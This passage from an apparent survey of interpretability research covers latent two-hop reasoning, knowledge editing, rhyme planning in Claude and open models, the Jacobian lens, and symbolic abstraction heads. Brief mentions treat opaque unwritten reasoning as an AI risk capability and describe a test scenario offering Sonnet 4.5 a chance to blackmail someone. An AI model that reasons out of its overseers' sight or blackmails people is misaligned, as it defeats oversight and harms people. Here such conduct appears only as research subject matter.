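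### Recalling the link and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) separately measures how often a model recalls the bridge entity when it processes a description of it, such as "the state containing Dallas", and how often the model then uses what it recalled to find the answer. For both measurements, the researchers altered something while the model was processing the prompt and observed how it responded.

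They deliberately did not look for the route that contributes most to the answer. A model may combine several routes, from matching words that often appear together to something closer to following a rule. A chain can be present even when it is not the main influence on the answer.

A model can fail to recall the bridge entity, or recall it and fail to use it. Suppose a model recalls the bridge entity on 80 of 100 questions but uses it on only 40. If it answers 60 correctly, it reached at least 20 of those answers without using the bridge entity. A researcher who only probed for bridge entities such as Texas would find them on 80 questions and overestimate how often the model links the two facts. A model that represents Texas but answers from a direct association is like model B in the example about Ann.

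### Why the second fact can come too late

A model can recall the bridge entity and have learned the second fact but still fail to combine them. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports strong evidence that models answer two-hop questions in sequence, first finding the bridge entity in the lower layers and then finding the answer in the middle and upper layers. The second step can therefore use only knowledge stored in the upper layers.

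We can follow this in an invented model with 12 layers:

1. At the word "Dallas", the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 add Texas to the residual stream.
2. An attention head in layer 5 copies Texas to the last word of the prompt.
3. The MLP in layer 8, whose weights store the state capitals, reads Texas and the request for a capital from the stream and adds "Austin".
4. The remaining layers carry "Austin" to the output.

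If only layer 3 stored the capitals instead, the model could still complete "The capital of Texas is", because "Texas" is in the prompt and its embedding is there from the start. But in the Dallas question, Texas does not appear in the residual stream until layer 4, after layer 3 has run. The model would answer each single question correctly but could not link the two facts.

A model may also need the same fact for either the first or the second step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses "Dallas is in Texas" in the first step. To name the state containing the city where Kennedy was shot, it must first identify the city as Dallas, so it uses the fact in the second step. If only the lower layers store this fact, the model can use it for the first question but not the second. To answer both, it needs another copy of the fact in its upper layers.

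Training on a fact by itself does little to make a model store a second copy of it in another layer, because one copy in any layer is enough to predict "Texas" after "Dallas is a city in". The second copy helps only with texts in which Dallas is an unstated intermediate step. This would explain why a model might fail to connect two facts it learned from separate texts. A direct association between the beginning and end of the chain can hide this failure when the two often appear together, as Dallas and Austin do.

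Longer chains need still more layers. To name the river that flows through the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to find Texas, then Austin, then the Colorado, and each step can begin only after the previous one has finished. *Hopping Too Late* tested only two-hop questions, but it says that longer ones probably involve similar mechanisms and that other pathways probably exist besides the one it studied.

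Writing out the intermediate step removes the problem. Once the model has written "Texas", the word enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. The same researchers accept that chain-of-thought prompting would be far more effective than relying on a single pass if the only aim were to answer such questions well.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, found a similar order in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. In one example, the model has to name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, so the bridge entity is Portugal. In 100 cases, they measured how much each component affected the bridge entity and how much it affected the final answer. The attention heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the answer. Many components affected both, so the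 two steps are only partly separate.

They also compared a two-hop question with the single question that makes up its second half. Answering the two-hop question requires identifying the developer of the game *Crysis 2*, Crytek, and then Crytek's language, English. Some components, concentrated in the middle and later layers, were active for the two-hop question but not for the question about Crytek alone. So for the two-hop question, the model evidently does not just run its usual search for Crytek's language a few layers later. This comparison covers only one example, though.

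### Changing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing is another way to test whether a model links its facts. It changes the model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. For example, a researcher might edit a model to place Dallas in Ohio, then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model should answer "Columbus" if it uses the edited fact, but should still answer "Austin" if it relies on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

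Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on MQuAKE, a set of 3,000 such edits. These are some of the results for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Part of the model it changes | Recalls the new fact (%) | Answers two-hop questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | one MLP layer | 61.5 | 17.8 |
| MEMIT | several early layers | 46.8 | 12.5 |
| WISE | later layers, with an added memory | 22.9 | 11.8 |
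| LoRA | the whole model | 52.9 | 42.0 |
| MCircKE | components used for the chain | 73.9 | 64.8 |

MCircKE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, traces which components matter for a two-hop question and trains just those, using only an example of the single fact. After an edit with ROME, the model recalled the new fact more than three times as often as it answered the two-hop questions correctly. The possibility that the model lacked the other fact it needed cannot explain most of this gap, because the same model answered far more of these questions correctly after an edit with MCircKE.

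Methods that change only early layers did worse on two-hop questions than methods that reach more of the model, which fits the constraint on layer order. An edit to an early layer should work when the new fact comes first in the chain and fail when it comes second, but the scores in the table combine both cases, so they don't test the constraint cleanly. A direct association could also produce some of the failures. If a model edited to place Dallas in Ohio still answers "Austin", the old association between the cities is a more likely cause than layer order, because the edited fact comes first.

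A result for GPT-2 Large also suggests caution about the scores. After an edit with MCircKE, the model answered 67.9% of two-hop questions correctly but recalled only 64.9% of the new facts. A model should not be able to use a fact in a chain more often than it can recall it. Either the model got some answers right without using the new fact, or the two tests count success differently. The gap between recall and use was also smaller in a larger model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which recalled 52.5% of the new facts and answered 32.9% of the two-hop questions after an edit with ROME.

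### When the prompt supplies both facts

If the prompt contains both facts, a model does not need to have stored them. To complete "Mia is a potter. Potters wear green. Mia wears", it only has to link the two sentences. But "green" is the only colour in the prompt, so a model could also get the answer by picking that word without linking them.

Adding a second, irrelevant chain exposes this kind of guessing. If the prompt also says "Tom is a baker. Bakers wear red", a model that picks any available colour will be right half the time, and with five chains it will be right a fifth of the time. On artificial problems like these, pretrained language models often guess at random among the plausible conclusions. After a few steps of further training, they become almost perfect and can handle longer problems than the ones they trained on.

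The speed of this improvement suggests that the models already had most of what they needed and were not using it. Failure on such a test is therefore poor evidence of what a model could do after a little practice. If the prompt has no distractors, a model may also succeed without linking the two facts.

Researchers have worked out how a three-layer transformer learns to do this when trained from scratch on similar problems. It guesses at first, then its attention changes abruptly and it begins to search in sequence. In the example above, early layers would find that Mia is a potter, and a later layer would use "potter" to find "green". The prompt contains both facts, so the weights don't need two copies of either, but the model still can't look for what potters wear until it has found Mia's occupation. The larger pretrained models may learn the same procedure during further training, but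 analyzing a three-layer model can't establish that.

### Unwritten answers from current models

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B are now old models, and newer ones appear to do more reasoning without writing out the steps, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview includes "opaque reasoning" among the capabilities relevant to its risk assessment.

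After more training, a model could score higher on two-hop questions because it stores more facts in its upper layers, where they are available for the second step of a chain. It could also score higher because it has learned more direct associations between questions and answers. Only the first would mean that it had become better at linking facts, so a higher score alone does not show how the model finds its answers.

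The choice of questions can help distinguish linking two facts from recalling a direct association. Suppose a model answers 480 of 1,000 two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning, all among the 800 for which it knows both facts. It then scores 60% on the questions it could have answered by linking facts. If 180 of the correct answers involve pairs that often appear together in text, as Dallas and Austin do, a direct association might explain those. The other 300 are better evidence that the model linked two facts, but an intervention would still have to show that changing the bridge entity changes the answer.

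The constraint on layer order may not apply to every new model either. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch on a report by The Information, OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which usually means running activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. If Astra works this way, a layer that stores the state capitals could run again after Texas has appeared in the residual stream, so the model would need only one copy of the fact. The press report does not establish how Astra answers two-hop questions, but a model with this design could follow longer chains than its number of layers would suggest, without writing down the intermediate steps.

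## Planned words and other concepts held before they are written

A model that answers "Austin" needs the concept of Texas only within one forward pass. Writing the second line of a rhyming couplet takes many passes, because the model writes one token at a time. The line has to make sense and end with a word that rhymes with the first line. The model could improvise, writing whatever fits and looking for a rhyme near the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads to it.

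In the strict sense, a model plans if it represents a future item before writing it and that representation shapes the steps leading to it. Suppose a rhyming couplet begins "The old dog slept beside the door". A probe at the end of that line may well predict that the next line will end in the same sound, but perhaps only because the activation still contains "door". Even if the probe finds a particular word, such as "floor", the representation of that word may have no effect until the model reaches the end of the next line.

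To test for planning, a researcher could replace "floor" with "shore" at the end of the first line and let the model continue. A model that plans might then write "and dreamt of waves upon the shore" instead of "and left his hair across the floor". If only the last word changed, the model held a word in advance but did not write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

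Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their attribution graph for "rabbit" showed important features active on the newline token, before the second line begins, though they had expected the model to improvise. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and these in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

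Suppressing these candidates at the newline, or adding others, strongly changed the probabilities of the last word. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, trying this edit at one token after another, and it had an effect only at the newline. Such tests need care. Reviewers of *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test of the planning site on open models, raised the issue of structural bias in its sweep across positions.

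The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which suits a line ending in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. The structure of the line also changed when they let the model rewrite the whole line after an edit.

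The researchers then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

"Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme. A general push towards green things might explain the meadow, but not why the word "green" so often came last. One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature partly represents the animal and not just the word.

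The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may have chosen the word without planning it.

### Smaller and larger open models

Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for the same mechanism in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They found no evidence of planning in the couplet they compare with Claude's. Features that promoted "habit" began to matter only at the final token, so the researchers suggest that the model improvises at that point by combining cues of sound and theme.

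Larger models plan more, though not always in the way Claude does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model and found an interpretable rhyming circuit only in the larger models. Even these models did little planning at the start of the second line. In an example from Qwen3 14B, features for being near the end of a line of poetry become active about halfway through the line. These features could indicate when to rhyme without specifying a word. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so this is not a fully independent check.

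*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting some planning even in the smallest models it tested, although less than in larger ones. Steering worked reliably in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the newline it worked only in some, including a Claude Haiku model, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The newline result is better evidence of planning, because if steering changes how the model represents a last word such as "door", the model may just retrieve the altered word through attention when it produces the rhyme.

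Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this possibility in three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and did so better in larger models. But patching the activations at the line break hardly changed the output of any model except Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word in the first line and did not use the information at the line break.

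In Gemma-3-27B, the causal role moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads recover about 90% of this transfer. However, these heads may transfer only a rhyme sound. To meet the strict definition of planning, the model would also have to write the rest of the line so that it leads to a particular word.

Size alone does not seem to determine whether a model plans. Steering at the newline worked in Gemma2 9B, but the larger Qwen3 14B did little planning before starting its lines. The studies also use different tests, and a model might pass one and fail another.

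Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the network in Leela Chess Zero, which is not a language model, represents future moves. Looking ahead matters more in chess than in writing a couplet. A sacrifice is good only because of the moves that follow it, whereas a language model can often fix a line of verse with its last word. A chess plan also depends on the opponent's replies, while a language model writes every word of its plan itself. The evidence from Leela therefore shows that such networks can learn to look ahead, but it reveals little about how often language models do.

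### The Jacobian lens

A transcoder can reveal a planned word only if it has a feature for that word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used a method that gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is the variant of the logit lens that uses a matrix of the average effects of small changes at one layer on the last layer. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

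J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they apply this matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If J_ℓ left the activation unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens.

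The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that occur in only one context. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score for "fight" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another, for an average of 2. A push along a different direction raises it by 4 in the first prompt and lowers it by 4 in the second, for an average of 0. The lens associates only the first direction with "fight". Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also show words the model is not about to write next.

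Typically, about 25 J-lens directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by adding together a small number of these directions. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance. J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token.

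Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space works like a global workspace, which in neuroscience means a small shared store that many brain processes can read. They take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

They also tested a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night." At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then measured how strongly the activation lay along the directions for "fight" and "light" and swapped the two values. The model now ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Because the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, the result meets the strict definition of planning, but it covers only one couplet and one intermediate word.

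### Report, reasoning and control

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model can report what the J-space contains by asking it to think of an item from one of fourteen categories and then name it. When the model was about to name a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". After they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model named rugby. This result follows partly from how the lens is constructed, because the lens consists of directions that make the model say particular words.

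They therefore also derived a direction for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, which had only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. If the J-space had no special role in reports, equal-sized edits using either part should have worked about equally well.

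For reasoning, they used two-hop questions such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On a set of 90 prompts, they again compared the J-space part of an independently derived direction with the rest:

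| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among top five outputs (%) | Reasoning: answer changes as expected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the concept | 59 | 61 |
| Rest of the concept | 5 | 28 |
| Rest of the concept, with the J-space held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The last row suggests that the rest of the concept affects the answer mostly because later layers use it to rebuild the concept in the J-space. Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, such as "8". That would be hard to explain if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8" and the swap worked by inserting the answer directly.

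In a longer calculation, the lens shows the steps in order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the lens, 21 ranks first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer.

Evidence that the model controls the contents of its J-space is more mixed. When the model was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "orange". When it was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". These words almost never appeared when the prompt did not mention the extra task.

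Mentioning the fruits or the sum, however, was nearly as effective at getting them into the J-space as telling the model to concentrate on them. When the model was told not to think about something, that thing appeared there about as often as when it was only mentioned. It appeared much less often only when it was described as irrelevant. These results are better evidence that the model has a limited ability to keep things out of the J-space than that it can bring them in deliberately.

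Concepts can also interfere with each other. The model held two unrelated concepts at the same token about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and the answer to a sum shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The answer appeared near the top of the lens's ranking in 95% of trials when the model only had to do the sum, and in 72% when it also had to think about something else.

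### Processing outside the J-space

For eight short passages, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's direction for the passage's language with its direction for another language. In one Spanish passage, they replaced Spanish with French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones.

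In another test, the model read text with lines of roughly equal length. When it only had to continue the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. The model evidently had information about line length in both cases but used the J-space only when it had to state the length or calculate with it.

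The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, leaving in place those for words the model was likely to write next. Even the heaviest version of this removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, or finding an answer in a given text. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps.

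Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic and the others flexible. The distinction is partly circular, because they also suggest defining "automatic" for language models as independent of the J-space. It is not intuitively obvious that picking the odd one out should be automatic and translation flexible. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

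### Checks by outsiders

Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts, and readers can try the lens on open models through the website Neuronpedia. *J-Space*, an informal explainer from Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The example helps confirm that the method can be repeated, but it doesn't show that a J-space plays the same role in other models.

*J-space, open models*, a web page by Elie, is a more ambitious follow-up. Elie, a self-described non-expert, calls the work "vibe coded", and an AI agent ran most of the experiments. The experiments showed a similar division into early, middle and late blocks of layers. They also tested how long a small change at one layer continues to affect the output, since a workspace that holds concepts might be expected to have lasting effects.

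In passages of 128 tokens, a change in one middle layer seemed to have an almost constant effect from about 12 to 96 tokens later, mostly because the passages were so short. In a Qwen model, the effect after 96 tokens was 56% of the effect after 12 in short passages, but only 26% in passages of 4,096 tokens. Changes in the early layers had the longest-lasting effects. If experts confirmed these results, they would count only against the claim that the middle layers have unusually lasting effects. The measurement averages over ordinary text, so it does not test whether a model can hold a particular concept when a task requires it.

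Anthropic also invited specialists to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the specialists, Dehaene and Naccache, helped to develop the neuroscientific theory. They wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey, and Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny can improve a paper, but it is not a replication. Outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights. They could, however, swap planned rhymes in hundreds of couplets on an open model, which would test planning much better than the single case of "fight" and "light".

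### Concepts without a word

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it has trouble with concepts whose names take several tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, the lens could show only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried a second method, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they collected passages that lead up to it without containing it, averaged the activations just before the word was due, and adjusted the average to distinguish it from the averages for other words.

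The template lens showed "photosynthesis" where the J-lens had shown only "phot". Swapping the template lens's direction for Tchaikovsky with its direction for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Across 126 questions, such swaps worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, while swaps using the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. Some concepts that the J-lens missed were therefore present in a form the model could use.

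A larger vocabulary still cannot name a concept that has no word. Othello-GPT has a direction for whether the disc on D4 is "mine", and the taxi model has a plane of directions for the way to its destination. Neither corresponds to an ordinary word, and a language model may have similar representations. Even a concept with a familiar name can be hard to find with the lens. In one test, a past-tense sentence shifted the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" remained far down the lens's ranking.

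Numbers are another doubtful case. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space usually changed the model's answers about capitals, languages and continents to match. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between small numbers failed in all 48. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions other than those that make it say the number words.

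A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are bound together, such as who has the key. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the model organises the contents of its J-space in ways the lens cannot show.

They report that most features outside the J-space concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a piece of code. But people or language models have to describe a feature in words before they can classify it this way, so features that are hard to describe are easy to overlook. This hardly matters for a planned rhyme, which is a word, but a plan made of positions or quantities could guide what a model writes without producing any recognisable words in the lens.

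## Rules that apply to new content

The J-lens tests for concepts that have names, such as "spider" or "fight". A rule like "end with the word you started with" has to work for any word, so it can't depend on the directions for particular words. Abstraction here means that a model applies the same internal operation to different content, including content it has never seen in that role.

Templeton and colleagues (2024), whose work Beckmann and Queloz discuss, found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Such a shared feature brings together many descriptions of one thing, but unlike a rule, it is not an operation that the model could apply to something else.

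A large set of narrow rules can also look like abstraction from outside. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to have separate rules for different rows of the board. A model that completes word patterns could likewise have one rule for "red", another for "blue" and so on, and get every familiar word right. New content can expose the difference, but it can be new in several ways. Suppose a model has trained on patterns such as "red blue red":

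| What is new | Test | Why it is new |
|---|---|---|
| The combination | "blue green ..." | Both words have been first and second, but never together |
| The role | "yellow red ..." | "Yellow" has only ever been the second word |
| The word | "dax wug ..." | Neither word appeared in training |

### A pattern of nonsense words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a mechanism for completing patterns of repeated tokens. In the ABA pattern, the third token repeats the first, so the invented prompt "dax wug dax, blick fep blick, zup mog" should continue with "zup". In the ABB pattern, the third token repeats the second, so the examples would be "dax wug wug" and "blick fep fep", and the answer would be "mog". The paper's own prompts used tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, which combined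 familiar tokens in new ways. After two examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues describe three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work at the third word of each example. At the second "dax", they attend to the first "dax" because the words match. But what they mainly copy is its place in the example, which marks the third word as an A. They produce much the same output at the second "blick".
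2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third word of each example, where they find A both times, and predict that the missing word is also an A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads attend to the word that fills the A role in the unfinished example, and copy "zup" to the output.

An ordinary induction head could not do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such a head completes ABCAB with C by finding what followed B earlier. In the nonsense prompt, "mog" has not occurred before, so the head has nothing to copy. Yang and colleagues also scored every head in the model on both tasks and found almost no correlation between the scores (0.11).

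### Separating the variable from the word

To find out whether a head carries the variable A or the word "zup", Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts that have the same answer but different rules:

| Rule in the examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | zup mog | zup |
| ABB | mog zup | zup |

Suppose they copy a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word "zup", nothing should change. If it carries the variable, the model should now treat "zup mog" as an ABB pattern and answer "mog". They measured the effect as

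s = (z\*(mog) − z\*(zup)) − (z(mog) − z(zup))

where z is a word's logit before the patch and z\* its logit afterwards. If "mog" goes from 3 to 7 and "zup" from 8 to 5, then s = 2 − (−5) = 7.

The patches had an effect in early layers at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the account predicts. Another test kept the rule but swapped the two words of the unfinished example, so only heads that carry the word itself should matter. Those heads were in later layers. When Yang and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads of any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Ablating low-scoring heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only once almost all heads were gone.

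The outputs of the abstraction heads still depend partly on the specific words. Yang and colleagues compared these outputs across prompts, and the similarities had a correlation of 0.56 with those expected if the heads encoded only variables and 0.24 with those expected if they encoded only words. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of words was over 98% accurate with entirely different words, so some part of the output does not depend on which words are used.

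The variable may be only a position. In both patterns, A is always the first word of an example and B the second, so "the answer is an A" and "the answer is the first word" are equivalent. In a test with longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, the symbolic induction heads located the relevant places mainly by position within the example rather than by the preceding variable. A rule about positions still applies to new words, so it satisfies the definition of abstraction, but it is simpler than the term "symbolic induction" suggests.

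Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. All nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families had the three groups of heads. The four GPT-2 models did poorly at the task and showed no robust evidence of abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in letter-sequence puzzles and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. Heads that mattered for the ABA and ABB word patterns also tended to matter for the letter puzzles, so these two tasks seem to share some heads. In verbal analogies, the heads that mattered for one relation often differed from those that mattered for another relation or for the other tasks, so verbal analogies seem to share little more than the general strategy.

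### Moving a rule between prompts

A function vector is a compact representation of a task that a model has learned from examples in its prompt. Researchers average the outputs of certain attention heads at the end of many such prompts, add the averages together, and insert the result into a prompt without examples. If the model then does the task, the vector was enough to specify it. Yang and colleagues credit this method to Todd and colleagues. They find that the heads whose outputs make up function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads (a correlation of 0.86).

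*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested this connection by intervention and looked for the same three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. All three models had the stages after a single example, even though Gemma completed only 17% of ABA patterns correctly at that point. With ten examples, it completed 99% correctly. The heads involved were mostly the same throughout, and the effect of a single head increased by as much as eightfold.

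She then inserted a function vector into prompts for Gemma that contained only an unfinished pattern, such as "zup mog":

| Intervention | ABA answers (%) | ABB answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11 |
| Function vector | 86 | 89 |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65 | 89 |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13 | 29 |

The vector can largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. Wessel had to add the vector at 25 times its normal strength, which would be enough to disrupt a model. However, random vectors of the same size produced the ABA answer only 0.5% of the time. She concludes that the examples strengthen a circuit that already exists in the weights. The results fit that conclusion, though the task is little more than copying the right word.

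To test abstraction most directly, Wessel took the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into a prompt with one example and entirely different words. In Llama, this worked as well as using a prompt with matching words, and both raised accuracy on ABA patterns to 83%. In Gemma, mismatched words produced only 69% of the improvement that matching words did, and in Qwen only 52%. The rule signal in these smaller models is therefore partly tied to the words it came from.

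A function vector can also be tied to the format of the question. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found them nearly perpendicular. They also found "concept vectors" that are more stable across formats but come from a largely different set of heads. They conclude that models contain abstract representations of concepts, but that different representations drive performance on these tasks. So a function vector that works for any pair of words may still fail when the question's format changes.

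Similar heads appear when models sort items into two classes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied three models of three to four billion parameters, using both ordinary and invented words as labels. It describes the heads that retrieve the right label as, in effect, induction heads that match on an item's class rather than the item itself.

### What training has to contain

It is hard to say which words are new to Llama in a given role, because nobody can check all of its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Their main models used the GPT-2 small architecture, and each prompt contained one complete example and one unfinished one. Webb also worked on the original study.

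These models developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the activation at the end of the prompt until the output layer could decode the correct word from it. The pretrained GPT-2 small in Yang and colleagues' study has the same architecture but showed no robust evidence of abstraction heads, probably because it lacked suitable training rather than capacity. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract sequence pattern.

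To measure how far a model relied on a general representation of the rule, Li and Webb edited the activation at the third word of the example. They subtracted the average activation for ABA patterns and added the average for ABB patterns, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires:

| Words in the vocabulary | Rules in training | Flip rate |
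|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The model with 100 words and two rules answered new prompts accurately after training on only about 1% of the 188 million possible ones, so it had not memorised them. Yet the edit hardly ever changed its answer. Li and Webb attribute the model's accuracy to simple statistics of the words. For instance, it could have learned a separate check for each word, such as whether "dax" is both first and third. A hundred such checks would cover every prompt, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10,000 checks.

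Another test reversed the roles of words that had appeared only as A or only as B during training. When every word had a fixed role in training, models with a 100-word vocabulary did well on ordinary tests but failed the reversed one. Models with much larger vocabularies passed both. A larger vocabulary evidently made the general rule easier to learn than a list of each word's role.

With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the model became accurate. Li and Webb compare this to grokking, in which a model memorises its training data and much later, often abruptly, starts to generalise. Beckmann and Queloz add that the model usually becomes simpler inside when it starts to generalise, as if a compact rule had replaced stored cases.

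Attention was not essential. A plain network of MLP layers, which received all the words at once, also reached a flip rate of 100%, although it needed about twice as many training steps. Li and Webb do not know how that network carries out the rule. Its success suggests that other networks may apply a rule to new content quite differently from the three-stage circuit.

### Logic with unfamiliar names

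Logic requires more abstraction because an argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject. B follows from "If A then B" and "A", whatever A and B stand for. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained 10-layer models on problems with up to 40 if-then rules. The models wrote out their reasoning, adding each newly proven fact to a list until they had proven the target statement or nothing more followed. The test problems used names that had never appeared in training.

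Models trained in the usual way struggled, partly because they could not tell the new names apart. A model chooses its next word by comparing its final activation with a vector for each word in the vocabulary. If two words never occur in training, nothing pushes their vectors apart. Lazić and colleagues proved that for ordinary gradient descent, each training step limits the distance between the two vectors to

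new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance

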